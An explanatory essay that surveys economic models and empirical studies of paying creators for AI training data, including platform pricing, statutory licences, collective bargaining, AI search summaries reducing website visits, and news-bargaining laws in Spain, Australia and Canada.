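Luo and colleagues model a company like Shutterstock or Adobe, which sells creators' pictures and offers an image generator trained on them. The model has two creators, one of whom makes better work. Each customer buys a picture from one of the creators, an AI image, or nothing. A customer values a creator's picture less the further it is from her taste, but the AI can match any taste exactly if the company has trained it on both creators' work.

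The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI images. Each creator receives a fixed share of the revenue from her own sales. If her income does not cover her costs of staying on the platform, she leaves and takes her training data with her.

The model compares two rules. Without payment, creators who sell on the platform must allow training, and the platform keeps all the AI revenue. With payment, creators can opt out, and those who take part split a share of the AI revenue equally.

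The table applies the model's formulas to the paper's example values, scaled to 1,000 customers and converted to euros. A customer would value a picture that exactly matched their taste at €70 if the stronger creator made it and €40 if the weaker one did. An AI image is worth €55 to every customer. Creators receive 30 per cent of revenue, and staying on the platform costs the stronger one €902 and the weaker one €516.

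| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | €27.50 | €35.10 | €62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | None sold | €55 | €55 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| AI images sold | None | 602 | 925 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | €2,604 | €2,773 | €8,135 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | €516 | €0 | €7,116 |
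| Platform's income | €10,588 | €42,892 | €38,894 |
| Consumer surplus | €9,813 | €6,209 | €281 |

Payment makes both creators much better off, but the weaker one no longer sells any pictures. Without payment, picture sales are her only income. If the platform charged more than €35.10, she would sell too little to cover her costs and would leave with her data, so the platform keeps the price down. With payment, her share of the AI revenue covers her costs even if nobody buys a picture. The platform can then raise the price to €62.50, which sends most customers to the AI even though it is no better or cheaper than it was without payment.

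Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, almost disappears because pictures cost more and the platform charges exactly what an AI image is worth to its buyers. Total surplus, the combined gains of customers, creators and the platform, still rises by about 5 per cent because more customers get an image that suits them. In this example the platform would lose about €4,000 by paying, so it would pay only if the law required it. If creators' costs were high enough, it would choose to pay, because relying on picture sales to keep the weaker creator would cost it more.

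The contrast is sharper when the AI is better. If an AI image were worth €70, every customer would choose it under the payment rule, and each creator would earn €10,500 before costs. Without payment, the creators' prices and sales would not change, and the platform would charge more for the AI. A photographer who mainly wants an income should therefore prefer payment, but one who wants people to keep buying her pictures may not.

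### When payment would not cost creators their sales

The result depends on one company setting both prices, as a stock library with its own image generator can. A chatbot developer that pays a levy cannot raise the price of a novel, so the model gives no reason to expect that a general levy on AI companies would reduce book sales.

It also depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to old work would have less reason to protect creators' sales. This is a serious limit, because a trained model keeps what it has learned from a photographer's work after she closes her account. Creators like her could lose sales without being paid.

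Other changes matter less. If customers find it hard to get what they want from the AI, the platform has to lower its price. But in the example, the weaker creator regains her sales only when the effort of prompting costs each customer about €36. Dividing the AI revenue according to quality instead of equally would move €2,081 from the weaker creator to the stronger one and leave sales unchanged. But if the weaker creator's work added very little to the AI, a quality-based payment might no longer cover her costs.

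Creators in the model cannot make new pictures or improve their work, so the model cannot show whether payment would increase the supply, a question Luo and colleagues leave open.

### When owners and developers cannot negotiate

Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that a developer using a vast number of works cannot negotiate with their owners in advance. Under strict copyright, the developer then trains without the works, so creators earn no licence fees. Without copyright protection, the developer uses everything, but some customers get an imitation from the AI instead of buying the original.

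The better of these two rules depends on how useful the works are and how much harm the AI does. Let ρ be the average probability that an AI customer can get an imitation of a work without buying it, and let γ measure how far the works reduce the cost of training a good model. With the simple cost functions in the paper, society is better off without copyright protection if

γ > ρ² ÷ [2(1 − ρ)]

When ρ is 0.2, γ has to exceed only 0.025. When ρ is 0.8, γ has to exceed 1.6, which is 64 times as much. Free training is therefore much easier to defend when AI rarely replaces the works it learned from.

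Exact copying is probably a small part of that harm. Peukert (2025) estimates in *The economics of copyright and AI* that extracting the first Harry Potter book from a language model would take at least 17 minutes and cost about $30, while a used copy costs less than $2. But AI output can be an adequate substitute for a work without copying it, and the effect of such substitutes on sales is harder to measure.

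Gans proposes letting developers train on everything and making them compensate owners whose losses turn out to be large. Suppose a textbook would have earned €100,000 but earns €70,000 because students use AI. If the law compensated losses above 20 per cent, the owner would receive the missing €30,000, but with a 40 per cent threshold the owner would receive nothing. In the model, this scheme gives developers full access and still rewards good new work, and a low threshold is best as long as the AI company can afford the damages. In practice, the owner would have to prove that AI caused the fall, rather than a rival's better textbook. Gans accepts that calculating damages has a cost, and for an author with small sales that cost could easily exceed the claim.

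In an earlier version of the paper, from April 2024, Gans also examined AI built on a few identifiable sources, whose owners can negotiate. He found that copyright protection is better than none in this case, because owners have to invest in the work before any deal and need some assurance of a return. This supports ordinary licensing for a news archive, even if a developer cannot license the whole web that way.

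*Generative AI and Copyright*, by S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), adds the passage of time to the analysis. In its model, free training can benefit everyone when existing material is plentiful, but it can hurt creators and consumers when material is scarce, because further progress then depends on people making new work. On that reasoning, a government might allow free training on ordinary English web pages but require payment for recordings in a language with few speakers.

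### How much new work matters

Peukert's study, written for the European Parliament, tries to put numbers on the main legal options. It assumes that AI becomes less useful as its training material goes out of date, according to

value of AI = value with fresh material × μ^m

where μ is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace those that have gone stale, up to a maximum of 1, and m measures how much freshness matters. If AI needs 100 new works a year and creators produce 80, μ is 0.8. With m equal to 1, AI loses a fifth of its value. With m equal to 0.1, it loses about 2 per cent.

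| Rule | Total benefit per year | Creators' gain after the cost of extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate for society | $98.8 billion | $0.003 billion |
| Voluntary licences with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Free training, no opt-out | $79.8 billion | No royalties |
| Free training with an opt-out | $73.9 billion | No royalties |
| Voluntary licences at the best rate for creators | $63.6 billion | $43.0 billion |

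The statutory licence ranks first because it gives developers access to all existing works and pays for enough new ones. Free training with an opt-out, which resembles the present EU rule, does badly because it reduces the available material without paying for new works.

Creators have good reason to dislike the statutory licence, the winning option. They would receive about $2.2 billion in royalties, but making the extra work would cost them nearly all of it, leaving $3 million. Voluntary licences would leave them more than $32 billion. The statutory licence still produces the larger total because consumers gain nearly $42 billion from the lower price of AI. A government that cares more about creators' incomes than about cheap AI could reject the recommendation even if it accepted the calculation.

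The best royalty in this study is also much higher than the levies under discussion in Europe. Under it, AI companies would pay $2.2 billion and keep about $2.3 billion, which implies a rate of nearly half their sales. Mistral suggested a levy of 1 to 1.5 per cent. The gap may be smaller now, because Peukert cites an estimate of only $7 billion for the industry's American revenue, and sales have grown since. But the calculation does not show that a 1.5 per cent levy would pay for enough new work.

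Peukert warns that the figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice. The most important uncertainty is m, which would be zero if old works kept all their value. Free training would then be better than the statutory licence, since a royalty would only make AI more expensive. News goes out of date quickly, but literature does not, so a single value of m for all creative work is doubtful. High administrative costs could also push the best royalty close to zero. The model takes technical progress as given, so it leaves out most of the harm that developers say a charge would do to research.

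### A single buyer and a shortage of originality

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) are less confident about individual rights. In *Market Design for AI*, they assume that every creator can negotiate at no cost, but only with one AI company, which sets the price. Because works overlap, a company that has already bought many crime novels learns little from another one. Each author who sells therefore reduces what the others can charge. In equilibrium, the quality of the AI's output is half what would be best for society.

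Original creators cut their effort most. It would be best for society if they invested heavily, because their work adds something the AI cannot get elsewhere, but the price does not reward them for it. A writer whose work is much like everyone else's would not need to invest much even in the ideal case, so a low price makes less difference to that writer.

The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for many creators together, as ASCAP does for songwriters. It would also take a percentage of everyone's usage income to support original work:

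payment = (1 − t) × usage income + w × originality score × cost of making the work

Suppose t is 10 per cent, w is 0.5, and two writers each earn €100 from usage. The first has an originality score of 0.8 and spent €200 on the work, so she receives €90 from usage and a bonus of €80, or €170 in total. The second has a score of 0.1 and spent €100, so he receives €90 and a bonus of €5, or €95 in total. Somebody would have to measure originality and check costs, and the model assumes the intermediary can do both. Farboodi and colleagues call the design tentative. They also see a political problem, because a majority of conventional writers could vote to abolish the bonus.

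The model leaves out creators' sales to the public, although its authors plan to add them. It therefore implies that people would have no reason to make anything if AI companies could train on their work for free, which is plainly too strong for novelists or musicians with paying audiences. The model fits better where the AI company is the main customer, as it might be for specialist training material.

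### Paying for sales instead of data

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) studies a different kind of platform, where creators can make content by hand or generate it with AI. Handmade content costs money to produce but lets a creator serve a particular taste. AI content costs nothing, but the creator has little control over the result. Without intervention, AI produces too much content for some parts of the market and leaves too little for others.

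The platform cannot tell which items people made by hand, so it pays a fixed bonus for any item that earns at least a set amount. Suppose a photographer could spend €100 making a picture by hand for a neglected taste and earn €120, or use AI to make one that earns €50 on average. She would use AI, because the handmade picture would return only €20. A €40 bonus for pictures that earn at least €100 raises that return to €60. If one in ten AI pictures also qualifies, the average return on AI rises only to €54, so she makes the picture by hand.

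The scheme can increase both the platform's profit and the amount of human work, since customers find more of what they want. It does not eliminate AI content. An accurate AI detector would allow rules at least as good as the bonus, but under certain conditions the bonus can do as well without one. Chaimanowong's analysis barely addresses creators whose work is valuable but unpopular, who would not reach the threshold.

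A bonus of this kind might also reduce the displacement in the model by Luo and colleagues, where paying the weaker creator for data lets the platform do without her sales. If she qualified for the payment only by selling pictures, the platform would still need customers to buy them. Neither paper tests this combination.

### What divides the models

The models by Gans, by Peukert, and by Farboodi and colleagues all predict that free training weakens the incentive to make good new work. Their results for strict copyright differ because they make different assumptions about bargaining. Gans assumes that no deal is possible with a large number of owners, so strict copyright keeps works out of training. Farboodi and colleagues allow deals but give the buyer control of the price. Peukert gives both sides some bargaining power, and finds that voluntary licences can pay creators very well but leave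 developers with fewer works and make AI more expensive for consumers.

Luo and colleagues' model differs from the other three because its creators have leverage without any right to payment. The platform needs new permission from them, so it protects their sales. That protection disappears when a developer already has the works and does not need the creator again, and the other three models are then a better guide.

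### How contributors reacted to AI

In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied Unsplash, a website where about 360,000 contributors let anybody use their pictures for free. In August 2020 Unsplash released data on 25,000 nature photographs that companies could use to train commercial AI. The researchers compared contributors whose photographs were in the release with those whose photographs were not.

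Contributors whose pictures were in the release left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40 per cent. A later version of the study found a fall of roughly 20 per cent, according to Peukert. Successful photographers and those with professional equipment reacted more strongly. Contributors with several pictures in the release reduced their activity almost twice as much as those with one. The reaction grew once the public became familiar with powerful image generators.

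The same photographers did not post less on Instagram, so they were withdrawing from Unsplash rather than giving up photography. Their withdrawal still matters to a developer that needs usable pictures, but it is weak evidence that people would take fewer photographs overall. Unsplash contributors had also been giving their work away, so payment might not bring them back.

Peukert describes three other studies of image and art platforms, two of which found falls of about the same size. Lin found a 21 per cent reduction on a platform that had used its contributors' material for training. Goldberg and Lam found that human-made images fell by about 20 per cent after a stock library began accepting AI pictures, although customers gained variety and bought more. Huang and colleagues found that creators became less active when the Asian platform Lofter introduced AI tools.

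The evidence from a rival that banned AI is less clear. Peukert reports that contributions there increased, but Peukert and colleagues had earlier reported that creators who stayed became more active while those with copyright concerns became less active. None of the four studies can show whether creators feared losing money or objected to AI for another reason.

Older evidence suggests that money can increase creative work. Peukert cites research showing that artists spend more time on their art when they expect it to pay better. When Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. Later copyright extensions, in Britain in 1814 and the United States in 1998, mostly raised the price of existing works and led to little new work. This supports the argument that a scheme should reward future work, since paying for books already in a training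 set resembles extending the copyright on old ones.

### Visits lost to AI answers

Google began showing AI Overviews, generated answers above the ordinary search results, to all American users in May 2024. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measures the effect using Wikipedia. About 40 per cent of visits to its English edition come from the United States. Most readers of the German and French editions live in European countries where Google did not introduce the feature by default until 2025.

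The researchers compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. After May 2024, average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7 per cent for the English articles and by 10.8 per cent for the German ones, a relative fall of about 5.5 per cent for the English articles (0.843 ÷ 0.892 = 0.945). The comparison with French gave a relative fall of 4.8 per cent. The researchers estimated the total loss at about 100 million visits a month.

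The effect on searches that showed an AI answer was probably larger, because the figures also include readers in other countries, other search engines and searches with no AI answer. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their visits dropped by 12 to 14 per cent. The estimate is valid only if English and German readership would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is plausible because the two moved closely together in the five months before the launch, but five months is too short to rule out every other cause.

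Wikipedia relies on donations and volunteers, so a lost visit harms it less directly than it harms a newspaper that sells advertising. The evidence for news is less consistent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, in which the median member's visits from Google search were 10 per cent lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported falls as gains, but the survey had no comparison group.

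*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news sites were losing visitors before Google launched the feature. Until May 2024, the fall was mainly among people who went straight to the sites, while visits from search stayed broadly stable. After that, both declined. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, so AI answers may not explain all of the later decline.

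Peukert cites an early study by Duch-Brown and colleagues that found no fall in total visits to American news sites compared with European ones after the launch. When ChatGPT began including links, visits to news sites rose, but readers viewed fewer pages per visit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a two-week experiment in which AI answers substantially reduced clicks among 1,000 users. They also cite a study that found more comments on Reddit, which has a data agreement with Google and is often linked in Google's AI answers. A site that the AI cites prominently may therefore gain readers while others lose them. A payment based on average losses would then overpay some publishers and underpay others.

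### Laws that made platforms pay for news

Some governments have already tried to make technology companies pay publishers for news. Spain passed a law in 2014 that required news aggregators to pay, and Google closed Google News there. Peukert reports that visits to Spanish news sites, which had been gaining readers from Google News, then fell by between 8 and 14 per cent. In Germany, Google News began asking publishers to opt in, and visits to those that agreed rose by 8 per cent.

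Under Australia's 2021 law, the government could force platforms to bargain with news publishers. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitrator would choose between their final offers. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week while Parliament was considering the bill, and the government softened the bill. Google and Facebook then signed contracts with publishers before the government used its new power against either company. These are the payments Sims put at about A$1 billion. The contracts are confidential, so it is hard to establish how much additional journalism they paid for. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its contracts.

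Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram instead, so publishers lost both payment and readers from Meta.

The laws worked only while the platforms wanted to carry news. If an AI developer owed money for each use of a publisher's articles, it could likewise stop looking them up, although it could not easily remove what a model had already learned. In December 2024 the Australian government proposed a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, with a deduction for payments to publishers. A levy on AI sales would work similarly, because a developer could not avoid it by dropping one publisher.

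### What restrictions might cost AI developers

The largest estimate of harm from restrictions comes from the Lisbon Council brief that Meta funded. Biga calculates that unrestricted access to training data could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economic output by 2035, compared with a rule requiring permission for every work. The present opt-out would preserve €942 billion of that, so the estimated cost of letting owners opt out is €258 billion.

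These figures depend on the assumption that a general permission rule would slow AI substantially, and they do not measure the cost of a small levy.

Biga's argument about timing applies more directly to a levy. He warns that early fees could prevent profitable products from developing, leaving no profits for creators to share. Charging a percentage of sales reduces that risk because a company with few sales owes little, but it could still hurt a company with thin margins. Biga also warns that companies will move to countries with looser rules, though a levy on European sales would still apply to them.

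Some independent evidence suggests that access to data matters. Peukert reports that countries with text and data mining exceptions or similar rules have had about 0.5 per cent faster growth in research output, patents and new companies. These countries may differ in other ways that the studies could not fully account for. Another study found that language models answered questions about copyrighted books better when those books were in their training data.

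Payment would also come on top of other large costs. Peukert cites estimates that training a leading model costs more than tens of millions of dollars, including staff and computing, and that this cost has been rising quickly. By September 2025, AI developers had made content deals worth at least $300 million. The companies that signed them could evidently afford to pay for some material, but a start-up might not be able to pay as much.
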